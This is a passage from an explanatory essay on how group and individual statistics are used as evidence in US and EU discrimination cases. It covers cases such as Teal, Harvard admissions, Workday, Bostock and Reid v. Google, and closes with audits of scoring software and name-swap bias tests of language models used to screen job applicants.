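Black candidates' pass rate was 68% of White candidates', which fails the four-fifths rule, and the difference was nearly four standard errors. But the state promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the White candidates. It argued that this "bottom line" showed the process as a whole had not harmed Black candidates.

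The Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. The plaintiffs were four Black employees who had failed the test, and the promotion of other Black employees did not help them. The majority said that Title VII protects individuals, not just the group's overall share of jobs, so the state had to show that the test was related to the job. Justice Lewis Powell dissented. He objected that disparate impact is a claim about groups, and that the majority let the plaintiffs use group figures to prove their case but did not let the employer use the same kind of figures in its defence.

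Powell is right that the two sides can use group statistics differently, but the difference is justifiable if the statistics are meant to identify a harmful requirement. A gap in the pass rate is evidence that the test excludes people, and later preferences for those who passed don't make the test more relevant to the job.

In Teal, Walk a Mile tables would have shown a disadvantage to the claimants' group on the test but not in promotions. An expert should therefore calculate a gap for each step that the claimants challenge, if the records allow it. A gap at one step can support a claim even when the final gap is zero or favours the claimants' group.

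In Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters (1978), the Supreme Court said that a balanced workforce has some value as evidence of an employer's motives in disparate-treatment cases, but doesn't excuse discrimination against a particular person.

### An average and an applicant at Harvard

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard, lawyers combined a group figure with a counterfactual about one person. The organisation sued in 2014, claiming among other things that Harvard discriminated against Asian American applicants compared with White ones. The economists Peter Arcidiacono, for the plaintiff, and David Card, for Harvard, analysed six years of admissions data.

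Their most important disagreement was over whether to include the personal rating as a covariate. Harvard's admissions staff rated each applicant on qualities such as kindness and courage, and Asian Americans received lower ratings on average than White applicants. Arcidiacono left the rating out because he thought it reflected bias. Card included it because it also captured information from essays and references that the other variables missed. His model showed no significant average effect of being Asian American on the chance of admission when it included the rating, but a significant disadvantage of about a third of a percentage point when it didn't. The economists also disagreed about whether to include groups with special advantages, such as recruited athletes.

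The plaintiff's filings also expressed the effect of race through attribute flips. They described an Asian American man, not from a disadvantaged background, with a 25% chance of admission. According to Arcidiacono's model, the same applicant would have had about a 35% chance if he were White, 75% if Hispanic and 95% if Black.

Ten percentage points sounds far more serious than a third of one. Part of the difference comes from the economists' different models, but part comes from the choice of applicant. In a logistic model, changing a characteristic multiplies the odds of admission by a fixed amount. Going from 25% to 35% multiplies them by about 1.6, which has a different effect at other starting points:

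| Chance as an Asian American | Chance as a White applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| 5% | 7.8% | 2.8 points |
| 25% | 35% | 10 points |

Harvard rejected more than nine in ten applicants. Many had almost no chance of admission whatever their race, which lowers the average effect of race. The plaintiff's example shows how much race could matter for a strong candidate, but not how much it mattered for a typical applicant. A court that hears only one of these figures could misjudge the effect. An expert can prevent this by showing how the effect varies with an applicant's chance of admission.

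Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019. She considered results with and without the personal rating and concluded that the statistics did not prove intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. The plaintiff had called no rejected applicant to testify, so its hypothetical man lacked the kind of support that real cases gave the figures in Teamsters.

The Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2023, holding that Harvard's racial preferences were unlawful, but it didn't settle the economists' dispute. Its opinion cited both a broad figure, that considering race reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%, and a narrow one, that a Black applicant in the fourth-lowest academic decile had a slightly better chance of admission (12.8%) than an Asian American in the top decile (12.7%). The second comparison is not a counterfactual, because the applicants' records differ.

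### Disparate-impact law since 2025

The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate-impact claims like the one that succeeded in Teal. In an executive order on April 23, 2025, President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC gave its staff until the end of the month to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The department's June 2026 opinion on the EEOC's guidelines continued this policy.

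Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so employees can still sue after the EEOC closes their complaints. The change has a larger effect under Title VI, because the Supreme Court decided in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under that law's regulations.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that December. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended.

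Group figures also remain evidence of disparate treatment, which was the claim in Teamsters and Hazelwood. A simple difference in selection rates is often not enough to prove it, because the employer will say the groups had different qualifications. A shift from impact claims to treatment claims therefore makes an adjusted figure such as the Walk a Mile gap more useful. The federal government still wants group statistics as evidence of disparate treatment, and in August 2025 Trump ordered the collection of more data on college applicants by race and sex to check whether colleges were obeying the Harvard decision.

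### Mobley v. Workday

The main test of these rules for hiring software is a private lawsuit. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its screening software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

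In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval to the age-discrimination collective. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The allegations include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. The judge called Workday's argument that the state's civil rights laws did not apply "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

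Software could supply the common practice that the majority in Dukes found missing. Wal-Mart left its decisions to thousands of managers, whereas Mobley alleges that one system scored and screened applicants for many employers. Lin treated the use of this system as a common policy for preliminary approval, which requires less than certifying a class like the one in Dukes. The employers' practices may turn out to have only limited similarity, because employers set their own job requirements and may use the software differently. An average over all the employers could then hide variation among them, just as an average over Wal-Mart's stores could hide variation among stores.

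Lack of data is unlikely to be the problem here. Suppose the software advances 20% of one million younger applicants and 19.8% of one million older ones. The difference is about 3.5 standard errors, which exceeds the "two or three" of Castaneda, but the older applicants' rate is 99% of the younger ones'. With samples this large, a court can learn much more from the size of the gap than from its statistical significance.

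## Lawsuits about one person

In the invented Workday example, the software advances 19.8% of a million older applicants and would advance 20% if it treated them like younger ones. About 2,000 of the 802,000 it turns down would therefore have advanced if not for their age. An older applicant who sued alone would have to show that they were one of those 2,000, and based on the group figure, the chance of that is about one in 400.

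### What the claimant has to prove

In an individual claim, courts usually ask whether the employer would have decided differently if the claimant's race or sex had been different. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the leading explanation of this test in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Three employers had dismissed workers for being gay or transgender, and the Court held by six votes to three that this was sex discrimination under Title VII. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If the outcome changes, that thing is a but-for cause. A decision can have several such causes, so an employer can't escape liability just by naming another one.

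Gorsuch also stressed that the statute forbids discrimination against "any individual". An employer that dismisses Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and Bob for being insufficiently masculine has broken the law twice, even if it treats men and women equally as groups. He relied partly on a 1978 case about a Los Angeles utility that made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was accurate, but any one woman might die as early as a man. By the same reasoning, the company in the earlier pay-rise example could not use its zero group gap as a defence against a woman in job A.

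This test is much closer to an attribute flip than to a structural counterfactual. Gorsuch imagines two employees whom the employer sees as identical except that one is a man and the other a woman. If an employer dismisses a woman for lateness and would have dismissed an equally late man, she has no claim of disparate treatment, even if her sex contributed to her lateness.

Changing a person's sex in a counterfactual requires deciding what else stays the same. Suppose an employer dismisses a gay man. A woman who shared his attraction to men would be straight, and the employer would have kept her. But if his homosexuality is held fixed instead, the comparison is with a lesbian, whom the employer would also have dismissed. The employers in Bostock pointed out that they treated gay men and gay women alike, and the majority replied that this only doubled their liability. Statistical analysis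 could not have settled that dispute, because the two sides agreed about what the employers would have done.

Since 1991, claimants have also been able to win under Title VII by showing that a protected characteristic was a "motivating factor" in a decision. They can win even if the decision would have been the same without it, but the remedies are then limited. Claimants who sue over race under the Civil Rights Act of 1866 have to meet the but-for test, according to the National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*.

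### Comparators instead of a causal model

Nobody can rerun a dismissal with the employee's race changed, so courts mostly proceed by elimination. The method comes from McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973), and the 2007 appeal opinion in FindLaw's *Reid v. Google, Inc* sets out its three steps as California courts apply them:

1. The employee shows that they belong to a protected group, were qualified or doing the job competently, and suffered something like a dismissal or demotion, and that some other circumstance suggests a discriminatory motive.
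2. The employer gives a lawful reason for the decision.
3. The employee shows that the reason is a pretext, or offers other evidence of intentional discrimination.

At the second step, the employer has to name its reason, so the claimant doesn't have to guess which covariates matter and can look for comparators to whom the same reason applied. In a regression, the expert chooses the covariates and the other side objects to the omissions.

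McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, and later refused to rehire him, saying he had taken part in a protest that blocked the roads to its plant. The Supreme Court said that evidence that the company had kept or rehired White employees who had done something comparably serious would be especially relevant. It added that figures on the company's general treatment of Black workers might also help, but might not settle a decision about one person.

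A single comparator can be weak evidence. Suppose managers dismiss half the people who break a certain rule, regardless of race. If a dismissed Black worker is compared with one White rule-breaker, the White worker will have kept the job half the time. If there were five White rule-breakers and all of them kept their jobs, the evidence would be stronger, because chance would produce that result only about 3% of the time. But if there were ten and the claimant's lawyer mentioned only the five who stayed, the evidence would again be very weak, so it's important to know how the lawyer found the comparators.

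### Reid v. Google

Brian Reid's case shows how this method can use group statistics. Google hired him in June 2002, aged 52, as a director of operations and engineering. In October 2003 it moved him to a new graduate programme for engineers, with no budget or staff, and two younger men took over his duties. Google dismissed him in February 2004, and he sued for age discrimination under California law. The trial court granted Google summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no factual dispute requires one. In 2007 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on the age claims.

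Matloff was Reid's statistical expert. He used regressions to analyse 1,718 employees in Google's operations and engineering departments and reported three main findings:

- Across all 1,718 employees, older people received lower performance ratings, and the relationship was highly statistically significant.
- Among 23 directors, ratings also fell with age.
- Among 18 directors, bonuses were 29% lower for every ten years of age.

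The last sample was smaller because, according to Reid, Google had not supplied full bonus data for every director. If the percentage compounds, a director would get a bonus about 40% lower than that of a colleague 15 years younger. Reid was 15 years older than Urs Hölzle, who took over as director of operations.

None of this concerns dismissals, the subject of Reid's lawsuit. Matloff didn't analyse them because, Reid said, the company was so new that it had dismissed few people.

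The Court of Appeal nevertheless held that the evidence should go to a jury. Google's lawyers criticized the study's methods and small samples, but Google offered no expert to show that these problems affected the results. The court treated the criticisms as arguments about how much the study proved, which is for jurors to decide.

That is a sound reason to let a jury hear the study, but 18 directors is still a small sample. The opinion calls the bonus result statistically significant but gives no confidence interval. If the result only just reached the 5% level, the data would be compatible with a reduction per decade of anywhere from almost zero to about 50%.

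The finding about ratings was probably more useful to Reid, partly because it covered far more people. Google later said that it had dismissed him partly for poor performance. If managers marked older people down because of their age, comparing Reid with younger employees who had the same rating would conceal the bias. The regression can't distinguish biased ratings from a real difference in performance, but it gives a reason not to assume the ratings were fair.

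Reid also had evidence about his own treatment:

- He said that Hölzle made remarks about his age every few weeks, calling his ideas "obsolete" and "too old to matter".
- He argued that the graduate programme was only a stop on the way out. The company ended it about four months after moving him there.
- He said his boss, Wayne Rosing, had told him only that he was not a "cultural fit". Google later cited the end of the programme and his performance, although it had admitted during the case that the dismissal was not related to performance.
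- In an internal e-mail, the human resources director wrote, "We'll all agree on the job elimination angle".

The Court of Appeal relied on this evidence and the statistics together. The California Supreme Court agreed with the result in *Reid v. Google, Inc.* (2010), but it had taken the case to decide how judges should handle objections to evidence and whether they could disregard "stray remarks" by colleagues. It didn't rule on whether a study of ratings and bonuses can support a claim about a dismissal.

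Google had also argued that Rosing was unlikely to be prejudiced against Reid's age because he was over 50 himself and had both hired and dismissed Reid. The Court of Appeal refused to draw this conclusion because there was evidence that other executives had taken part in the decision. The same argument succeeded against the employees in Schechner v. KPIX-TV (2012). *Statistical Evidence May Show Prima Facie Age Discrimination in California* reports that the federal appeals court in that case accepted that statistics can satisfy the first of the three steps in an age case, but that the employees could not show that the station's reasons were a pretext.

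### An engineer and a death sentence

David Foroudi had weaker statistics than Reid and much less supporting evidence. He was an engineer at Aerospace, a non-profit research organisation, which laid him off in 2012 along with 305 of its roughly 4,000 employees. The California Court of Appeal upheld summary judgment against him in *Foroudi v. The Aerospace Corporation* (2020).

The plaintiff's figures came from tables and charts supplied through the president of his union, who said that the layoffs had fallen heavily on workers over 50. Nobody identified the person who had done the analysis. The trial judge excluded it without giving grounds, and the appeal court held that it was hearsay and would have been insufficient even if admitted. In a disparate-treatment case, statistics must show a significant disparity and rule out nondiscriminatory explanations for it. These statistics did not account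 for experience, performance or the future need for an employee's skills.

The court was a little too critical of the figures, because they included the company's annual rankings of its employees, which managers based partly on performance and skills. But a better analysis would not have supplied the other evidence Foroudi needed. Aerospace said it chose him because of his low ranking, his limited background in satellite navigation, and past warnings about his communication skills and breaches of travel policy. He replied that the problems were minor. The court said he needed to show that Aerospace had kept younger employees who had comparable problems and were otherwise similarly placed, and he had not tried to.

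Foroudi pointed to a colleague 14 years younger who took over his work. But Aerospace had merged the two men's duties, so Foroudi would have had to show that he was at least as qualified as the colleague for the combined job. He also tried to add a disparate-impact claim, which the union's figures would have suited better, but he raised it too late.

The claim in McCleskey v. Kemp (1987) failed despite far better statistics. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, had been sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a White police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases by David Baldus and colleagues. After adjusting for 39 non-racial variables, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was White as when the victim was Black.

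The Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid and rejected the claim by five votes to four. McCleskey had to prove that the decision-makers in his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, and the majority held that a statewide pattern did not prove this. It distinguished employment cases, in which fewer decision-makers consider fewer factors and the employer can explain its decisions. A separate jury decides each capital case, and jurors don't normally have to explain their verdicts. The decision therefore doesn't bar statistics from all individual claims.

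### What a group figure implies for one member

Suppose that an employer rejected 100 older applicants and would have rejected 60 of them anyway. Forty people lost a job because of their age. Without further information about who they were, each of the 100 has a 40% chance of being one of them. In general, the chance is

(r − r₀) / r

where r is the actual rate of rejection, or of another bad outcome, and r₀ is what the rate would have been without discrimination. Since a civil claim normally has to be more likely true than not, a group figure can be enough by itself only if discrimination has more than doubled the rate. The formula gives very different answers for examples that all involve discrimination:

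| Example | Actual rate | Rate without discrimination | Chance that it decided one person's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older applicants in the Workday example | 80.2% | 80.0% | 0.25% |
| Résumés with Black names, no callback | 93.55% | 90.35% | 3.4% |
| The employer with 100 rejections | 100 people | 60 people | 40% |
| Georgia murders like McCleskey's, White victim | 34% | 14% | 59% |

The résumé figures come from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, in which callbacks were so rare that most applications with Black names would not have received one with White names either. The experiment is excellent evidence that employers discriminated, but it gives any one unsuccessful applicant almost no evidence to use in court.

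The last row uses Baldus's estimates for cases of moderate seriousness, the group in which he placed McCleskey's. Justice William Brennan made a similar calculation in his dissent and concluded that most defendants sentenced to death in Georgia for killing White victims would have been spared if their victims had been Black.

All four percentages depend on the estimated rates being correct. If some people benefited from the discrimination, the first, second and fourth are only minimums, as in the pay-rise example. All four also depend on the claimant being typical of the group, so they may not fit a very strong or very weak candidate.

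Evidence about the individual can then raise or lower the starting figure:

new odds = old odds × (how likely the evidence is if the person was wronged ÷ how likely it is if not)

At 40%, the odds are 40 to 60. If a hostile remark from the manager is three times as likely when age decided the case, the odds become 120 to 60, and the chance rises to 67%. The same remark would raise the 3.4% only to about 10%. (A remark that the manager made to every older applicant would add nothing, because it wouldn't distinguish those who lost out from the rest.)

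Reid's combination of evidence makes sense on this view. The regressions made age a more plausible motive, and the remarks and changing explanations connected it to his dismissal. However, Matloff's study contained no rate of dismissal, so nobody could have used it to work out Reid's starting figure. Reid also lacked the help that employees received in Teamsters, where the employer had to justify its individual decisions once the government had proved a general practice.

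### A formal version of comparators

Situation testing is an established way of finding comparators systematically. The version for datasets takes a person who complains about a decision, finds the most similar people inside and outside the protected group, and compares how often each set was refused. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, combine it with structural counterfactuals. For a woman whom a bank has refused a loan, their method works as follows:

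1. The analyst uses a causal model to calculate what her record would have been if she were a man. In their example, a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,948 become $50,796 and $13,852.
2. The analyst finds the k women whose records are most similar to her actual record.
3. The analyst finds the k men whose records are most similar to her counterfactual record. In ordinary situation testing, they would be the men most similar to her actual record.
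4. The analyst subtracts the share of these men who were refused, p_t, from the share of the women who were refused, p_c.
5. The analyst calculates a lower 95% confidence limit for the difference:

(p_c − p_t) − 1.645 × √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k]

A positive difference is a potential case of discrimination, and it is statistically significant if the lower limit is above zero.

Alvarez and Ruggieri tested this on 5,000 artificial loan applications, 1,712 of them from women. The bank ignores sex and approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. But they constructed the data so that being a woman lowers both salary and balance. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the bank refuses 60.9% of the women and would refuse 38.7% of them if they had been men.

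The plain counterfactual test, which compares each woman only with her own counterfactual, finds 376 women (22%) who were refused but would have been approved as men. The other methods' results depend on k. The table gives the number of cases, with the statistically significant ones in brackets:

| Method | k = 15 | k = 30 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 (44) | 65 (57) | 204 (148) |
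| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (272) | 313 (306) | 534 (519) |
| The same, also counting the woman and her counterfactual | 420 (272) | 434 (307) | 557 (520) |
| Plain counterfactual test | 376 (241) | 376 (253) | 376 (352) |

Comparators can mislead because a claimant just below a threshold can easily find similar people just above it. In the first row, the bank ignores sex, so a man and a woman with identical records always get the same answer, and a perfect matching method would find no cases. The 55 cases arise because the nearest men were similar but not identical. The women in these cases had an average score of about $224,800 under the bank's formula and the men about $227,900, on either side of the cutoff.

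The counts also rise with k, because larger sets contain people who resemble the complainant less. If k were large enough to include everybody, the individual test would give every woman the same group figure, the overall difference between women's and men's refusal rates.

The intervals for four of the women show what the method adds to the plain test. Each set contains 16 people, because it includes the woman herself or her counterfactual:

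| Woman | Similar women refused | Men like her counterfactual refused | Difference | Lower limit | Would her own result change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 44 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| No. 218 | 9 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.36 | Yes |
| No. 150 | 16 | 15 | 0.06 | −0.04 | Yes |
| No. 147 | 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | No |

For No. 150, the one approved man must be her own counterfactual, because the plain test found that her result would change. The data were built from the causal model, so the model is correct and she would certainly have got the loan as a man. The interval still makes her case look insignificant because it reflects the results of the people around her.

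No. 147 has the opposite problem. Alvarez and Ruggieri present her as someone who suffers discrimination even though the bank's decision about her is counterfactually fair. But a counterfactually fair decision gives her the same result as her counterfactual, who was approved, so she must have been approved too. When k is 15, the method adds 44 women to the plain test's 376, and the averages they report imply that all 44 got their loans, though their neighbours may have had a grievance.

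The interval for No. 44 has zero width, a known fault of this formula when a proportion is 0 or 1. Even if all 16 similar people were refused, the underlying refusal rate could be as low as about 83%. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention other formulas for small samples, and a court should insist on one of them.

The method is therefore better at showing whether a refusal is part of a local pattern than whether sex changed the result for one person. When an analyst can run the bank's program and trusts the causal model, the plain test shows directly whether sex changed that person's result. Comparing neighbours is more useful for human decisions that nobody can rerun. In either case, the structural version relies on the model's equations, which are hard to check.

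It also fits American disparate-treatment law poorly. Changing only the sex of the 376 women would not change the decision for any of them, so none would meet the test in Bostock. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed the method for indirect discrimination in European Union law, which covers apparently neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group.

A second experiment, on people who belong to two protected groups, applies an invented admission rule to the law school survey that Kusner and colleagues used. With k set to 15, Alvarez and Ruggieri found 130 non-White women with a potential claim when they treated being a non-White woman as a single characteristic. They found only eight when they required a disadvantage by race and a separate one by sex. Of these two approaches, they say, EU law recognises only the second. Much of the difference probably arises because sex mattered little in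 these data, so many of the 130 may have had an ordinary race claim.

A harder case is a non-White woman who would still be rejected if she were a White woman or a non-White man, but would be admitted if she were a White man. Changing only her race or only her sex would not reveal that her rejection depended on the two together.

### Explaining an automated decision

People rejected by a program often can't run any of these tests, because the company has the program and the data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives them some access. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but according to the ruling, Dun & Bradstreet had told her little more than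 that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, C-203/22, says that the company must explain to her, in terms she can understand, which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

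The ruling suggests this counterfactual about one person as one suitable form of explanation, but doesn't require it in every case. The ruling also concerns transparency rather than discrimination, so a company could comply by telling a customer that a higher income would have changed the result, without revealing anything about the effect of her sex. If the program uses sex or age directly, the same kind of explanation could show the effect of changing it. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had also wanted the company to disclose the scores it calculated in the six months before and after the claimant's, so that the claimant could check its explanation. Those scores might also have helped her find comparators.

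The explanation doesn't require a causal model, because the company only has to change the inputs and see what its program does. No court is known to have based a decision on a discrimination claim on a structural counterfactual, and Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote in 2025 that causal fairness methods "have yet to be used beyond academic circles". A claimant might find a structural counterfactual useful if the employer's earlier discrimination had shaped the record, for instance if Foroudi's managers had ranked him low because of his age. But he could also have challenged the ranking directly, with evidence about how his managers made it, and a jury would probably find that evidence easier to judge than a set of equations.

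## Internal audits

An internal auditor can run their company's program whenever they want, on every real applicant and on invented applicants, whereas Dun & Bradstreet's customer had to go to court to find out how the company's program had used her data.

An auditor also has to find the cause of discrimination in order to repair it, whereas a claimant can prove that an employer discriminated without knowing which rule in its software was responsible. The auditor can use a chart with 400 points on it, because nobody has to explain the results to a jury. False alarms matter less than they do in court, since each one wastes perhaps half an hour of a reviewer's time. The auditor can therefore follow up signals that would be too weak for a court, often with a few more queries.

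Google's *Fairness*, a lesson for software developers, recommends running both an aggregate and a counterfactual analysis where the data allow it, because correcting a few unequal pairs may leave a problem that affects a whole group.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 loan applications, 400 of them from women. Its program uses 40 fields from each application, including the applicant's title (Mr or Ms), to compute a score from 0 to 100, and approves anyone who scores at least 60.

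The auditor first calculates the two group gaps, adjusting for age, debt, branch and working hours. Women average 62 points and would average 63 if the program treated them as it treats men, a gap of −1.0 with a standard error of 0.7. Men average 63 and would average 63.5 as women, a gap of −0.5 with about the same standard error. Either gap could be due to chance. The lender approved 59% of the women and 62% of the men, so it also passes the four-fifths rule comfortably. The only hint of trouble is that both gaps are negative, since they would have opposite signs if being a woman lowered everyone's score by the same number of points.

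The auditor then looks at the individual gaps. For 320 of the women they lie between −1 and +3 points, and for the other 80 between −12 and −6. A flexible model can produce a wide spread from noise alone, so the auditor recalculates the gaps a few hundred times, each time shuffling the labels "woman" and "man" among the applicants. A cluster like that of the 80 women almost never appears in the shuffled data, so it is probably real.

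To find out what the 80 women have in common, the auditor splits the applicants by each covariate in turn. Branch and age make no difference, but working hours separate the two clusters completely:

| Working hours | Women | Mean score | Approved | Men | Mean score | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 320 | 64 | 210 | 570 | 63 | 352 |
| Part-time | 80 | 54 | 26 | 30 | 63 | 18 |
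| All | 400 | 62 | 236 | 600 | 63 | 370 |

Scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 among people of the same sex and working hours, so the standard error of the part-time difference is 10 × √(1/80 + 1/30) ≈ 2.1 points. The nine-point difference among part-time workers is more than four standard errors, which is convincing even after several splits, but the one-point difference among full-time workers is not convincing.

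A claimant's expert could have done all this with the same records, but the next step requires the live program. The auditor changes Ms to Mr in all 400 women's applications and runs them again. No score changes, so the nine points must come from another field in which part-time women and men differ.

The auditor changes the other fields one at a time and traces the difference to income. The program averages income over the past 24 months and counts months of unpaid leave as zero. Among the part-time applicants, 48 women and three men had taken unpaid leave, and none of the full-time applicants had. When the auditor averages only the months worked, these 51 people's scores rise by 16 points on average. The mean score becomes 63.6 for part-time women and 64.6 for part-time men, a difference of one point.

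The new calculation reverses 28 rejections, 26 of them women's. Before anyone changes the program, reviewers read those 28 files and find that 22 of the applicants are back at work at their old pay. The other six are still on leave with no return date, so the lender has a reason to treat their income as low. The repair should therefore ignore only leave that has ended. The statistics and the reversed decisions could not have shown this, because the program has no field for a return date.

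The group gap and the title flip would each have cleared the program if the auditor had used them alone.

### Ranking cases for review

Barach automates counterfactual tests of hiring software and lists the cases for review. For each candidate, the method sets the protected characteristics and their close proxies to the values of the most favoured group, scores the candidate again and flags the decision if the result changes. This takes two queries per decision. Reviewers start with the cases in which the score changed most.

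Barach tested the method on American census records, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for being hired. Reviewers who checked the top 5% of decisions would find 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% if they chose cases by group membership. The comparison favors the method because Barach uses the same rescoring to define who was harmed.

An earlier version, which ranked candidates by the share of their score that came from protected features, did worse than chance at identifying the changed decisions. A large share may not change the result for a candidate 30 points below the cutoff, but two points can change it for someone just below.

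Barach reports that protected features add an average of 7.5 points to the privileged group's scores, relative to the baseline. This figure looks wrong because the baseline is supposed to consist of the privileged values themselves. If the program favours those values, the group's average should be zero or negative.

Auditors can catch some errors of this kind by checking that the individual results average to the group result. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* presents a software package that calculates both. In its law school example, the predicted grades of White students average 0.978 higher than those of Black students. The package attributes 0.554 of this gap to race directly and 0.429 to earlier grades and test scores, though the two parts add up to slightly more than the total. Yet when the package changes the race of individual students, their predictions move by only 0.001.

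Fairness can differ between the group and the individual, as Mahajan concludes, but that can't explain these numbers. The example assumes that race and grades have no common causes, so the whole 0.978 would be an effect of race, and individual effects close to zero can't average to 0.978. The two calculations probably rest on different estimates of race's effect, and an auditor should resolve the conflict before reporting either result.

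### Reports of intermediate detail

An auditor can report the gap for a few kinds of people, which gives more detail than a single number but is shorter than a full list. Matloff's dsld software does this at covariate values the user picks.

Mittal and colleagues give an example with the census data on programmers and engineers:

| Person described | Women's predicted wage minus men's | Standard error |
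|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$10,031 | $2,153 |
| 2 | −$5,750 | $1,527 |
| 3 | −$24,857 | $3,849 |
| 4 | −$6,102 | $1,334 |
| 5 | −$9,713 | $1,724 |

When they instead match men with similar women and average the differences, they get $9,635, close to the $9,724 that Matloff's linear model gave for men. All five gaps in the table have the same sign, so the average doesn't obscure anyone among these five who gains from being a woman, though it does obscure the third person's gap.

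In the fitted equations, men with a doctorate earn $8,635 more than men with a master's degree, other things being equal, while women with a doctorate earn $1,338 less than women with a master's. The model produces a gap as large as the third person's $24,857 only for people with a doctorate, so the third person must have one. Only 2.1% of the women have a doctorate, and the standard error on the $1,338 estimate is about $3,300, so an auditor should treat the gap as a lead to follow in the personnel files.

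The choice of people matters. One dsld function picks five rows at random if the user doesn't name any. For the invented lender, a random sample of five applicants would include none of the 80 part-time women about two-thirds of the time.

*Data Science Looks at Discrimination* (Matloff, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), the manual for dsld version 2.0.0, describes another function, which plots the average outcome against one numerical covariate, with a separate line for each group. The function can restrict the plot to a subset, such as defendants with at most four prior convictions. The lender's auditor could plot part-time applicants' scores against months of unpaid leave. If the women's and men's lines coincide, the gap arises because women took more leave. If the women's line is lower at the same number of months, the program must be penalising them in some other way as well.

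Matloff and colleagues also provide a search for confounders, meaning variables that help to predict both the outcome and group membership. They suggest that the analyst may then consider leaving these variables out. That advice is wrong for a true confounder, because omitting it causes the bias that inflated Firm B's pay gap. *Quick Start*, the package's introductory guide, is more careful, warning that adjusted associations alone don't establish discrimination or its cause, and that choosing the variables requires knowledge of the subject.

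### Name-swap audits of language models

When the lender's auditor changed Ms to Mr, one run per applicant was enough, because the program always gives the same record the same score. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so if an employer uses one to screen résumés and the decision changes when the name is changed, the name may not be the cause.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of identical candidate profiles, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. Each model answered yes or no to a phone interview for 24,024 pairs. Five of the models illustrate how little the average reveals about individual decisions:

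| Model | White callback rate minus Black | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 points | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | −3.01 points | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | −0.16 points | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 points | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | −0.67 points | 2.3% |

Only the 2023 model significantly favoured White names. The later ones favoured Black names or showed no clear difference. With GPT-5.4-mini, the White name alone got the interview in 871 pairs and the Black name alone in 904, so the differences nearly cancel out in the average. Gemma has a larger, statistically significant average gap but changed its decision in less than a third as many pairs.

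The last column may overstate the share of applicants whose name decided their case, because some decisions could change between runs even when the name stays the same. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treat the answers as deterministic, but other researchers have found that models can still vary between runs at this setting. If rerunning GPT-5.4-mini with the same name changed 6% of its decisions, only about 1.4 points of the 7.4% could be attributed to names. Gao and colleagues don't report how often such reruns change decisions.

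In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise synthetic résumés under names from eight groups (four racial groups, each split by sex). Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed the candidate. Two judge models then scored each candidate's fit for the job out of 10. The researchers ran everything twice.

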